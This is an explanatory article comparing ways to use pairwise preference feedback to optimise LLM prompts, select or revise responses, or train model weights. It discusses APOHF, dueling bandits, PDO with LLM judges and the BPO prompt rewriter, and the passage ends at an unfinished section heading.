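# Optimising prompts or optimising responses from preference feedback

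## What preference feedback can be used to change

Preference feedback is a judgement of which of two outputs is better, without a numeric score. Developers collect many of these judgements to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have also used far fewer judgements to find better wording for the prompts given to LLMs. Anyone with a set of judgements therefore has to decide whether to use them to change the model or the prompt.

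Take a travel agent who answers customers' questions with the help of a model that another company runs on its own servers. She can send text and receive text, and that is all the access she has. She asks what there is to do in Atlantic City and gets two answers. One runs through the boardwalk, the casinos and the beach in a single paragraph. The other covers much the same ground as a numbered list, with a sentence or so on each item, and she prefers it. (The agent is invented, but the answers are real ChatGPT output, which Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, print in full.)

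She could use her choice to improve the prompt. If she adds a standing instruction that asks for a numbered list with some detail on each item, it will affect the answer to every later customer, whatever the city. Or she could leave the prompt alone and improve only this answer. She would keep the list, perhaps ask the model for thirty more versions, compare some of those too, and send the customer the one she prefers. Tomorrow's answer about Lisbon would not benefit from that work. She cannot change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, but the company could. It would add her choice to a dataset with thousands of others and adjust the weights so that answers like the list become more probable for everybody.

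ChatGPT users have seen requests for preference feedback. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, quotes one: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The feedback is meant to improve ChatGPT and leaves the user's prompt unchanged.

### What "optimising responses" means

Authors use overlapping terms for these procedures. Lin and colleagues call one variant of their method "response optimization", meaning that they sample a pool of responses to one prompt and find the best through pairwise choices. In OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization*, "optimizing for outputs that are more likely to be favored" means training the model. A claim that optimising responses beat optimising prompts could therefore come from an experiment in which the model never changed or from one in which it was trained.

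From here on, *prompt optimisation* means changing the text given to a model, whose weights stay fixed, so that people prefer its responses more often. *Response selection*, as Lin and colleagues use the term, means sampling several responses to one prompt and using preferences to pick the best. *Response revision* means rewriting a response over several rounds, guided by preferences or by a model of them. *Preference training* means updating the weights so that preferred responses become more likely; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are the best-known methods. *Direct optimisation of responses* covers selection, revision and training. A *frozen model* is one whose weights stay fixed, either because its users choose not to change them or because, like the travel agent, they have access only to an interface.

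Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use "prompt-level preferences" to mean preferences between responses to a fixed prompt, not preferences between prompts.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Lin and colleagues call direct scoring by users "usually infeasible and unreliable", although a mark out of ten would seem to give an algorithm more information than a choice between two answers, since it also shows how much better one answer is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a rater who judges one item on its own has no reference point, so staying consistent depends entirely on her. If the travel agent gave the first answer a seven, she has to remember what seven meant when she scores the fortieth. In a comparison, the other answer is the reference point.

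Recent measurements mostly support this. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) tested both formats with eight participants and converted their direct ratings into comparisons so the two could be compared. Comparing was faster than rating, and participants agreed with one another more when they did it. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) ran a similar test with five experts judging paintings across fifteen combinations of category and quality. The experts agreed more on pairwise judgements in fourteen of the fifteen by one calculation and in all fifteen by another. The gain was largest for overall quality, which fits the idea that comparison helps most with vague criteria, such as "the better answer".

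Language models show the same pattern as judges. *QuRating* (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo to judge the writing style of a set of documents and compared the results with human judgements using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect. Pairwise judgements reached 0.79 and individual marks 0.61. This matters for prompt optimisation because many later optimisers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that compares two outputs in place of a person. *PrefPO* (2026) is one of them, and it describes another, PDO, as an extension of Lin and colleagues' work that replaces the human.

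Raters can agree and still be wrong, though, and comparing responses introduces distortions of its own. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied LLM judges, putting two responses side by side amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. The preferences can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that seeing a second answer changes the verdict. Annotators used the same 1 to 7 scale to score each response alone and with another in view, and the resulting orderings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities in the two situations. If so, neither format measures quality neutrally, and comparisons are useful mainly because they are quick and repeatable.

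A forced choice can also be uninformative. The forum complaint about ChatGPT describes two answers that differed only in a capital letter, and other cases in which both answers were wrong. The usual remedies, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, are a "no difference" option, which researchers commonly count as a 50% chance that each answer is preferred, and an "incomparable" option, which removes the pair from the data.

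### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, an algorithm needs some assumption about how they relate to quality. The usual one is that every option has a *latent score* $u$, a quality that nobody observes directly, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(u(A) - u(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

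This is the *Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability of choosing the higher-scoring answer approaches 1 as the gap widens. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probability. Choices can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good.

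If A has a score of 0.85 and B has a score of 0.45, the gap is 0.4, and A wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60% of the time. With scores of 1.0 and 0.0, the gap is 1, and the better option wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73% of the time.

These numbers are very low if the scores are accuracies, as they are in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments. There, a prompt's latent score is the share of 20 test examples that the model gets right with it, so two prompts can differ by at most 1. In one task, the model had to return the second letter of a word. A prompt that asked for exactly this scored 1.00, and an earlier candidate, which asked for the position of the first "a", scored 0.00. With these raw scores in the formula, the user picks the useless prompt 27% of the time, though it is hard to imagine a person choosing it after seeing both sets of answers.

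Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling the scores. Their experiments used a *simulated user* instead of people, meaning a program that produces preference feedback from a known score. They normalised the scores to N(0, 100) before generating feedback, so that it would not be too noisy. In standard notation this means a standard deviation of 10, although some of the response scores they print are as high as 180, which would fit 100 better. Even at 10, an option one standard deviation better than its rival wins more than 99.99% of comparisons. The simulated user was therefore far more reliable than the 60% and 73% figures suggest, since those come from applying the formula to raw scores. The scale of $u$ determines how careful the person is assumed to be, so it is worth checking in any simulated result.

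How often the better option wins also determines how much feedback a search will need. If it wins 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 independent comparisons of the same pair identifies it with a probability of about 85%. If it wins 73% of the time, a majority vote over five comparisons is slightly more likely to identify it.

In principle, one can use the formula in reverse to infer the strength of a preference from its frequency: a 60% win rate implies a gap of about 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum have two objections. First, preference datasets typically contain each pair only once, so there is no frequency to observe. (A fitted model can pool evidence from different pairs, but then its estimate of strength depends on the formula being right.) Second, and more fundamentally, the frequency of a preference may not reflect its strength. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling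 mistake, and accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. Both choices have win rates near 100%, so the model gives them about the same weight.

Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the improvement. They collected amounts from five labellers for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and the labellers reported that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing a response. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. The result is therefore better evidence that people can state the strength of a preference than that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model fails in practice.

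### What one comparison is evidence about

The travel agent's single click carries different information depending on what she means to change.

If she is choosing between two prompts, she has seen one response from each, on one question. The losing prompt may have produced an unusually poor response, and it might do better on Lisbon. Lin and colleagues identify the randomness of the model's responses and the variability of human decisions as sources of noise, and both affect a comparison of prompts. Choosing was easier for their simulated user on the instruction tasks, because its choice depended on accuracy over all 20 test examples. A person who looks at one pair of answers supplies much less evidence about how a prompt will do on new inputs.

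If a rater is choosing between two responses, she judges the same text the customer will receive. The only noise is the variability in her own judgments, so a comparison is most informative here. It also applies the least widely, because it concerns one answer to one question.

In preference training, the click is evidence about a general tendency of the model. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the model learns to generate preferred responses with higher probability and dispreferred ones with lower probability. But we can't tell from her choice alone whether she liked the list because it was a list, because it was longer, or because it named the nightclubs. The other pairs in the dataset have to settle that. This is one reason the two methods compared in *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) use such different amounts of data. The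 paper's own method turns 20 preference pairs into a written system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before each user's question, while the DPO training it is compared with uses about 1,000. The small number is enough only if a short set of explicit rules can express the preferences, which the paper states as an assumption.

Not knowing how strongly someone prefers a response also matters more in some cases than in others. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm restricted to plain choices between responses can always find the model that its developer would most prefer. In their illustration, model A corrects a critical medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100, and model B improves the style on two others, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons. Such trade-offs also occur in training. When they followed 100 validation examples through a DPO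 run, the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began, although the overall loss fell. The same difficulty should apply to a prompt that serves many inputs, since a new wording can also help on most questions and do serious harm on a few. It does not arise when someone picks the best response from one pool, because that requires only the order of the responses.

### The access each approach needs

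Prompt optimisation requires the ability to change the prompt, send text to the model and read its reply. In Lin and colleagues' procedure, the user supplies a few examples of the task or a first draft, from which an LLM generates 200 candidate prompts. A dueling bandit, a method that learns which option is best by comparing pairs, then chooses which two prompts to try. These steps all take place outside the model that answers the questions.

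Response selection leaves the prompt unchanged but needs many samples for each one. Lin and colleagues drew 50 responses to every question, increasing the model's randomness so that the responses would differ, and this sampling must be repeated for every new question. They suggest the method for people who cannot choose the prompt, such as a provider that has to answer whatever its users type. Response revision also needs only the text interface, but it takes further calls to the model in every round.

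Preference training requires access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to train on a customer's behalf. Google Cloud offers this for some Gemini models and accepts up to ten million text examples. *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, lists 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. OpenAI is closing its equivalent in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of services being withdrawn. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. A provider's business decision can therefore prevent users from training a model that they could train before.

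The trained model is also available only as long as its base model. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, for example, shut down together with the base model on 23 October 2026. The travel agent can paste her prompt into the successor the same day, but she would have to compare answers again to see whether the wording still works well.

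## Searching for a better prompt with pairwise choices

The travel agent wants a standing instruction that brings every answer closer to the list she preferred. She writes a rough version, and an LLM rewords it into a pool of candidate prompts. A program picks two of them, sends a customer's question to the frozen model with each, and shows her the two responses. She clicks on the better one. The program uses her choice to update its estimates of how good the candidates are, then picks another pair. When she stops, the program reports the prompt it rates highest.

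Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they choose the pair and how much they infer from one click about prompts whose responses the user hasn't seen. Far too many clicks are needed for the obvious approach of comparing two prompts until the better one is clear. If the better prompt wins 60% of comparisons, a majority vote needs about 65 of them to be right 95% of the time. A pool of 200 prompts contains 19,900 pairs, so testing every pair to that standard would take about 1.3 million clicks. A knockout tournament has only 199 matches but would still take about 13,000 clicks, and the best prompt would win it only about two times in three, because it would have to get through seven or eight matches with a 5% chance of losing each one.

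Lin and colleagues stop their search after 150 clicks, which is fewer than the number of candidates.

### How APOHF chooses a pair

The algorithm, APOHF (automated prompt optimisation with human feedback), can manage with so few comparisons because it uses similarities between the 200 candidate prompts. MPNet, a pretrained language model, turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If "answer as a numbered list" wins a comparison, the estimate for "reply in numbered points" should rise too, even though the agent has never seen an answer produced by the second prompt.

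The estimates come from a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. It takes a prompt's embedding $x$ and outputs a predicted latent score $h(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the small network's own weights. The weights of the frozen model play no part. After every click, APOHF resets the network and trains it on all the choices so far, by minimising

$$\ell_t(\theta) = -\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big[y_s\log\sigma\big(h(x_{s,1})-h(x_{s,2})\big)+(1-y_s)\log\sigma\big(h(x_{s,2})-h(x_{s,1})\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

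Here $y_s$ is 1 if the first prompt won comparison $s$ and 0 if the second did, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The sum is small when the network gives winners higher scores than losers. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner scores 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. The last term penalises large weights, which helps keep the network from overfitting to a small number of choices.

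The first prompt of the next pair is simply the one with the highest predicted score. The second maximises the predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$x_{t,2}=\arg\max_{x}\; h(x;\theta_t)+\nu\,\big\lVert\nabla h(x;\theta_t)-\nabla h(x_{t,1};\theta_t)\big\rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ describes how a prompt's score would change if the network's weights shifted slightly. Two prompts with similar gradients are hard for the network to tell apart. The matrix $V$ accumulates the gradient differences of the pairs the user has already compared. The bonus is therefore large for a prompt that differs from the first one in a way that earlier comparisons have not covered, and zero for the first prompt itself. The constant $\nu$ scales the bonus. With $\nu=0$, the formula taken literally would pick the same prompt twice.

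When the search stops, APOHF trains the network once more and reports the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has tried. This may not be the prompt with the most wins, because beating a strong prompt raises the predicted score more than beating a weak one.

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, supply the theory for this kind of rule. They measure *regret*, which is how far the scores of the two options shown fall short of the best available score, summed over all rounds. They prove that, under certain conditions, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. One condition is that the network must be very wide, and the required width increases with the number of rounds and options. A layer of 32 units is very unlikely to be wide enough. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the rule to work,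 but not a guarantee for APOHF, and Lin and colleagues claim only a "high-level" justification.

The algorithm also assumes that the user answers at once. Suppose the travel agent asks colleagues to make the comparisons, and half of her requests get no reply. A program that counts silence as a vote for the second prompt will underrate whatever it puts first. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same rule for choosing pairs but divides each vote for the first prompt by the probability that a reply arrives, so in this case each of those votes counts double. The program has to know that probability in advance. If replies go missing at random, leaving out the unanswered pairs would also avoid the bias, so the correction seems most useful when a system records silence as a vote for the second prompt.

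### Results with simulated users

Lin and colleagues tested APOHF on 30 instruction tasks, such as turning a word into its opposite or sorting a list. To build each pool, they showed ChatGPT five worked examples at a time from a set of 100 and asked for the instruction that described them. The choices between prompts came from their simulated user, with each prompt's accuracy on 20 test examples as its latent score.

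They compared APOHF with three alternatives. Random search ignores the feedback. Linear dueling bandits work much like APOHF but assume the score is a linear function of the embedding. DoubleTS trains ten small networks instead of one and uses their disagreement to decide what to explore. The prompt that APOHF reported had the highest average accuracy across the 30 tasks throughout the search.

Individual tasks took very different amounts of feedback:

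| Task | Accuracy at the start | Later accuracy | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.45 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Informal to formal | 0.39 | 0.47 | 10 |
| Word sorting | 0.40 | 0.85 | 60 |
| Larger animal | 0.30 | 1.00 | 120 |
| Sentiment | 0.00 | 0.90 | 120 |

On the antonym task, the search began with an instruction to add "un-" to each word and moved on to "provide the opposite of the given words". On the sentiment task, the leading prompt after 60 rounds was "provide an output based on the given input", which still scored 0.00. The search took up to 60 more rounds to reach an instruction to label the sentiment as positive or negative.

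Anyone who wanted those labels could have typed that instruction in a few seconds, and a user who had 100 examples with correct answers could measure each candidate's accuracy on them instead of comparing candidates. So the instruction tasks fairly test whether the search can find a good prompt from choices alone, but they are poor examples of when someone would want to use it. The travel agent is a better example because she has no answer key and may recognise the style she likes more easily than she can describe it.

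The image experiments come closer to that situation. The imagined user has a picture in mind and chooses between images made by DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Lin and colleagues wrote detailed descriptions of four scenes (a garden, a street, a café and a room full of spotted objects) and reworded each to get a target prompt. A candidate's latent score was the similarity between its image and the target's, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images as numbers. APOHF again beat the three alternatives on every scene.

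This search was easier than a real one, though, because ten of the pool's 200 prompts were close rewordings of the full description. The other 190 came from random subsets of its sentences, with each sentence having a 30% chance of inclusion. A real user's pool might contain nothing close to the picture she has in mind. In this experiment, APOHF's small network took the generated images as input rather than the wording of the prompts, so it could rate a candidate only after DALL-E 3 had drawn it. A pool of 200 prompts therefore requires 200 images.

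Lin and colleagues ran their ablations, tests that remove or alter one part of a method at a time, on a variant that chooses among responses instead of prompts. Picking pairs at random while keeping the network made the results much worse, and so did setting $\nu$ to 0. Raising $\nu$ from 1 to 10 did little harm, since it affects only the second choice and the first is always the current favourite, so a high guess for $\nu$ is safer than a low one.

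The noise ablation matters more for real use. When Lin and colleagues made the simulated user less reliable, APOHF's lead over the other methods shrank, and at the highest noise levels every algorithm performed about equally. The main experiments used a very reliable simulated user, and a real person comparing two answers to a single question is much noisier. The simulations don't show whether APOHF's way of choosing pairs would still help with feedback that noisy.

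### Keeping a tally for every pair

APOHF assumes that every prompt has one latent score. An older family of methods does not make this assumption, and the best-known later prompt optimiser of this type uses one of these methods.

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) describes the dueling bandit problem with $K$ options, where option $i$ beats option $j$ with an unknown probability $p_{ij}$. The *Condorcet winner* is the option that beats each of the others more than half the time. If preferences are circular, there may be no Condorcet winner, and the usual fallback is the *Copeland winner*, the option that beats the largest number of others.

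Their algorithm keeps a tally of wins and losses for each pair and turns it into a range of plausible values for $p_{ij}$. The range is a Beta distribution, which is wide after a few comparisons and narrow after many. If prompt A has won three of its four comparisons with B, a random draw from the distribution still puts B ahead about 19% of the time. If A has won 30 of 40, this happens in about one draw in a thousand. Each round then goes as follows:

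1. Give every prompt the benefit of the doubt by adding a margin to its observed win rates, and count how many rivals it could plausibly beat. Keep only the prompts with the highest count.
2. Draw a plausible win probability for every pair. From the prompts that remain, choose the one that beats the most rivals in this draw.
3. Make fresh draws for how likely each rival is to beat that prompt, and choose the rival with the highest value. Leave out any rival that has already clearly shown itself to be better.
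4. Compare the two and update the tally.

The random draws are a method called Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, and the algorithm's name refers to using it twice per round. A prompt with only a few comparisons sometimes gets a high draw and is compared again, while one that has lost many comparisons almost never does.

Wu and Liu explain the elimination in step 1 with an extreme case. Prompt A beats every other prompt 50.1% of the time. Prompt B loses narrowly to A but beats all the rest every time. Without the elimination, the algorithm could keep choosing B for a long time, because B tends to beat more rivals in each draw. With it, the algorithm eventually settles on A, the Condorcet winner, though most people would rather deploy B. Wu and Liu concede in a footnote that the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate, may be a better criterion in this case. The Bradley-Terry-Luce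 model rules the case out, since it implies that a prompt that beats B about half the time must do about as well as B against the other prompts.

Because the algorithm keeps a separate tally for each pair, nothing it learns about one pair carries over to another. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts, from 190 for a pool of 20 to 19,900 for a pool of 200. In Wu and Liu's bound on regret, a pair's contribution grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance of the win probability from one half. A pair with a 51% favourite can therefore add a hundred times as much to the bound as a pair with a 60% favourite, and the proof excludes exact ties. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of these methods, adds that regret rises with the number of joint winners, because the algorithm breaks ties at random and keeps exploring all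 of them. Two rewordings of the same instruction will often be nearly tied. The travel agent could use either, so this does no harm if she stops instead of waiting for the algorithm to separate them.

### Replacing the person with an LLM judge

In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) call human comparisons "impractical at scale". Their method, PDO, uses an LLM judge instead and chooses which prompts it compares by Double Thompson Sampling. Their version of step 3 leaves out rivals that the first prompt already clearly beats, whereas Wu and Liu's leaves out rivals that clearly beat the first prompt. The DoubleTS that lost to APOHF used ten neural networks instead of tallies, so that result doesn't show that APOHF is better than PDO. Wu, Verma and colleagues did not test APOHF.

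PDO also changes its pool of prompts during the search, whereas APOHF keeps the same 200 throughout. In the reasoning experiments, PDO started with 20 prompts and ran 30 rounds of 25 comparisons each. After rounds 10 and 20, it dropped the ten weakest prompts, and an LLM wrote ten new ones by changing the tone of the best three, adjusting their wording or adding examples. This step, which Wu and colleagues call mutation, raised final accuracy by a statistically significant amount on 8 of 16 tasks and made no clear difference on the others. On a puzzle called Web of Lies, for instance, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.98.

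Each run uses 750 comparisons, five times as many as Lin and colleagues requested from their simulated user, and a program completes them quickly. On a question-answering dataset, ten rounds of PDO took three to four and a half minutes.

Wu and colleagues first tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, using Llama 3.3 70B as both the model and the judge. They compared it with methods that also need no correct answers: no special prompt, two standard prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning or a plan, and SPO, which keeps one prompt at a time and replaces it whenever a judge prefers a revised version. PDO had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks. Its largest lead was on tracking seven shuffled objects, where it scored 0.641 and the next best method scored 0.543. On two of the other three tasks, it did worse than no special prompt.

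The question-answering tests used MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, and isolated the effect of choosing pairs well. After 15 rounds, Double Thompson Sampling had found prompts that averaged between 4.11 and 4.61 on a five-point scale, depending on the type of question. Choosing pairs at random led to prompts that scored 0.04 to 0.13 lower across the four types. This difference is small, so if the judge costs almost nothing per comparison, someone could reasonably choose pairs at random and run more comparisons.

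PDO uses a Llama model as the judge instead of a person, and the loss is clearest on a task about geometric shapes. When two prompts led to different answers there, the judge picked the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 89% on the seven objects task and 85% on Web of Lies. PDO's chosen prompt scored 0.598, but the same pools contained better ones, since accuracy rose to 0.712 when Wu and colleagues used the correct answers to choose. With a perfect judge, their search found the best of 20 prompts by round 4, whereas with the Llama judge, the leading prompt's true rank on the geometric task stayed around sixth to eighth however long the search ran.

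A stronger judge helps a lot. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the correct geometric answer 87% of the time, and PDO overtook SPO on that task when Sonnet was the judge. Since the judge is needed only during the search, Wu and colleagues suggest paying for an expensive one and then using the finished prompt with a cheaper model.

They also checked whether Llama's scores merely reflected its own biases. Four other models rescored ten PDO prompts and ten SPO prompts on one type of question, and all four scored PDO higher, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Ten volunteers then compared PDO and SPO outputs on 20 examples where Llama had scored the two differently, and their judgements matched Llama's 87% of the time on average.

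These checks concern quality that most people would recognise. The judge's instructions were to look for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. They didn't mention that this travel agent likes numbered lists or finds one sentence on each item enough. If she can write her preferences into the judge's instructions, she can put them in the prompt instead and skip the search. A judge makes sense when the aim is a generally good answer, but the only evidence of what a particular person wants is her own choices, which PDO doesn't collect.

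### Rewriting each prompt instead of finding one

APOHF and PDO both end with a single prompt for a whole task. This works for antonyms, where every input calls for the same operation, but less well when the inputs have little in common. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* using OPRO, a method in which an LLM proposes new prompts after being shown how earlier ones scored. They ran a separate search for each of eight categories of everyday request. In more than half of the categories, the winning prompt produced worse answers than the original requests. For summarisation, one search ended with "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?", which is useless for any text that isn't about a technique.

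Their own method, BPO, is a prompt rewriter, a trained model that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the frozen model, so users can write their prompts as usual. For example, BPO turns a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code into a request for the consequences, and on a second pass it adds the length of the war and the Holocaust as points to cover.

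To train the rewriter, Cheng and colleagues needed pairs of prompts, an original and an improved version, and they built them from preferences between responses:

1. They took a prompt with two responses, one preferred and one dispreferred, from four public datasets.
2. They showed all three to ChatGPT and asked it to compare the responses, then to improve the prompt so that it would lead to answers more like the preferred one. ChatGPT had to keep all the original information and avoid adding detailed demands taken from the good answer.
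3. They discarded faulty rewrites, such as those in the wrong format, which left about 14,000 pairs.
4. They trained Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, to produce the improved prompt from the original alone.

The rewriter is trained to imitate edits that ChatGPT made when shown the preferences, not on the preferences themselves. The filtering in step 3 used fixed rules and did not involve running the new prompts to check whether they got better answers. Just over a third of the pairs (5,000) come from a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the preferred response, so BPO reflects both human and machine judgement.

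Once trained, the rewriter works with any model that accepts text. Cheng and colleagues tried it on five commercial models of 2023, with GPT-4 judging the answers to rewritten and original prompts on four sets of questions. The win-rate difference, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, ranged from +8.8 for Claude 2 to +22.0 for gpt-3.5-turbo. (They also set BPO against training the model with PPO and DPO.)

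To see how much of this came from the preferences, they asked gpt-3.5-turbo to improve the prompts without any feedback data. The win-rate difference fell from +22.0 to +4.6, or from +19.3 to +6.5 with Claude as the judge.

The gap between the two methods varied widely by test set. On Vicuna Eval, a set of 80 mostly open-ended questions, rewriting without feedback did nearly as well as BPO, at +26.3 against +28.7. On Self-Instruct Eval, which has 252 requests written by experts, it did harm, scoring −18.7 against BPO's +13.1. The published averages weight each set equally. Weighting each question equally would put BPO at about +20 and the version without feedback at about −1. Evidently, ChatGPT could easily make a loose question more elaborate, and BPO's advantage was largely that it didn't spoil prompts that were already specific.

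It is less certain that the preferences explain the whole gap between +22.0 and +4.6. BPO is a Llama model trained on thousands of rewrites, while its rival was gpt-3.5-turbo working from an instruction, so the two differ in more than feedback. A cleaner test would train the same Llama model on rewrites that ChatGPT made without seeing the two responses. Some of the gap might remain, but we can't tell how much from the existing results.

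## Selecting and revising responses to a fixed prompt

A better prompt improves the answers on average, but the model samples each one partly at random, so some are still better than others. Someone who can't change the prompt, or has already improved it, can use that variation. The simplest way is *best-of-n selection*, which means sampling $n$ responses to the same prompt and keeping the best. The travel agent would be doing this by hand with her thirty extra answers about Atlantic City.

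The benefit of adding responses shrinks quickly as the pool grows. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 5 responses is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 50 is 2.2, and the best of 100 is 2.5. Going from 50 to 100 doubles the compute needed for sampling and adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Finding the best of 50 responses by knockout takes 49 comparisons even if the agent never makes a mistake, and she would have to start again with the next question. A program can save most of this effort by training a scorer on her comparisons and using it to rank responses she has never seen.

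### One network for every question

Lin and colleagues do this with a version of APOHF. Its small network takes the embedding of a question joined to one response, whereas the network in their prompt search took the embedding of a prompt. The options also change from round to round because each question has its own pool of responses, while the prompt search used the same 200 candidate prompts throughout. The loss, the retraining after every click and the rule for choosing pairs are unchanged.

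To test APOHF, Lin and colleagues took ten questions from a public dataset of human preferences published by the AI company Anthropic, sampled 50 ChatGPT responses to each, and cycled through the questions in a fixed order. The simulated user was a *reward model*, a model trained on preferences to give a response a numeric score. This one was a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After each round, each method selected the response it ranked highest for each of the ten questions, and Lin and colleagues averaged the reward model's scores for these responses. APOHF did better than random search, linear dueling bandits and DoubleTS.

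For the Atlantic City question, APOHF's chosen response scored 81.96 at the start, 91.46 after 10 rounds and 180.14 after 20. The final response is the numbered list that the travel agent preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, and the gap of about 98 points between the first and final responses means this simulated user would almost always choose the list. On a question about life insurance, the score rose from 45.54 to 100.96 in the first 10 rounds, and APOHF was still choosing the same answer after 20.

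These improvements needed very little feedback on each question. With ten questions in rotation, 20 rounds include only two comparisons of answers about Atlantic City, so the simulated user had seen at most four of the 50. The network probably learned from the other questions that lists or longer answers tend to win, and applied this to Atlantic City. If so, the travel agent's clicks on Atlantic City could also help with Lisbon, as long as a program learns from them and samples a new pool of answers about Lisbon. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured performance on the same ten questions that supplied the comparisons.

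Their comparison with DoubleTS was also slightly uneven. APOHF reported the response that its network scored highest, while DoubleTS reported the one scored highest by a network drawn at random from its ten. Some of APOHF's lead may come from the randomness in DoubleTS's final choice.

### Choosing which responses to compare

The experiment borrowed its set-up and DoubleTS from *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study that did test new prompts. In that study, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and an algorithm chose two of them for a simulated user to compare. The simulated user was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on the same Anthropic data.

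It was far less consistent than Lin and colleagues' user. When it compared the same pair twice, it chose the same response only about 62% of the time on average, as expected if the better response won about three comparisons in four. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this as disagreement among a pool of raters, since they think one person would rarely contradict herself on the same pair.

They compared four ways of choosing the two responses:

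- *Passive exploration* shows two random responses, which was the usual practice in RLHF.
- *Boltzmann exploration* trains one network to predict scores and tends to show responses with high predictions.
- *Infomax* trains ten networks and shows the pair whose outcome they disagree about most.
- *Double Thompson Sampling* also trains ten networks. It draws one at random and takes that network's favourite response, then draws again until it gets a different favourite.

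Double Thompson Sampling nearly always shows responses that at least one network scores highest of the hundred. Infomax has no such restriction, so it can use comparisons to determine which of two poor responses is worse. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind.

For the test, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 new Nano responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulated user compared each pick with a single ordinary Nano response. Double Thompson Sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration also chose from 100 candidates but had no measure of uncertainty and did worse, so the advantage of Double Thompson Sampling came partly from tracking which scores were uncertain.

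A tenth of 30,000 comparisons is still about 3,000. A provider with many users could easily collect that many, but the travel agent would need days to make them. The DoubleTS result in Lin and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this study, because they used 150 comparisons, ten questions and almost no noise. Which method is better may depend on the amount and quality of the feedback.

Dwaracherla and colleagues never changed Nano's weights. They used best-of-$n$ as a substitute for training that takes less compute, with $n$ controlling how far the output moves from the model's usual behaviour towards what the reward model scores highly. This saves compute only while researchers are experimenting, because best-of-100 needs a hundred samples for every answer and a trained model can answer with one.

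A sequel, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), trains the language model as well. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, it matched the results of standard RLHF on 200,000. It also predicts, by extrapolation, a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices. The algorithm chooses pairs by infomax, the rule that had performed less well in 2024. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative.

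The sequel doesn't compare infomax with Double Thompson Sampling, so it doesn't show that infomax is now the better of the two. Infomax may have succeeded there because a model in training produces fewer and fewer poor responses, so fewer comparisons are wasted on them.

### Turning preferences into criticism

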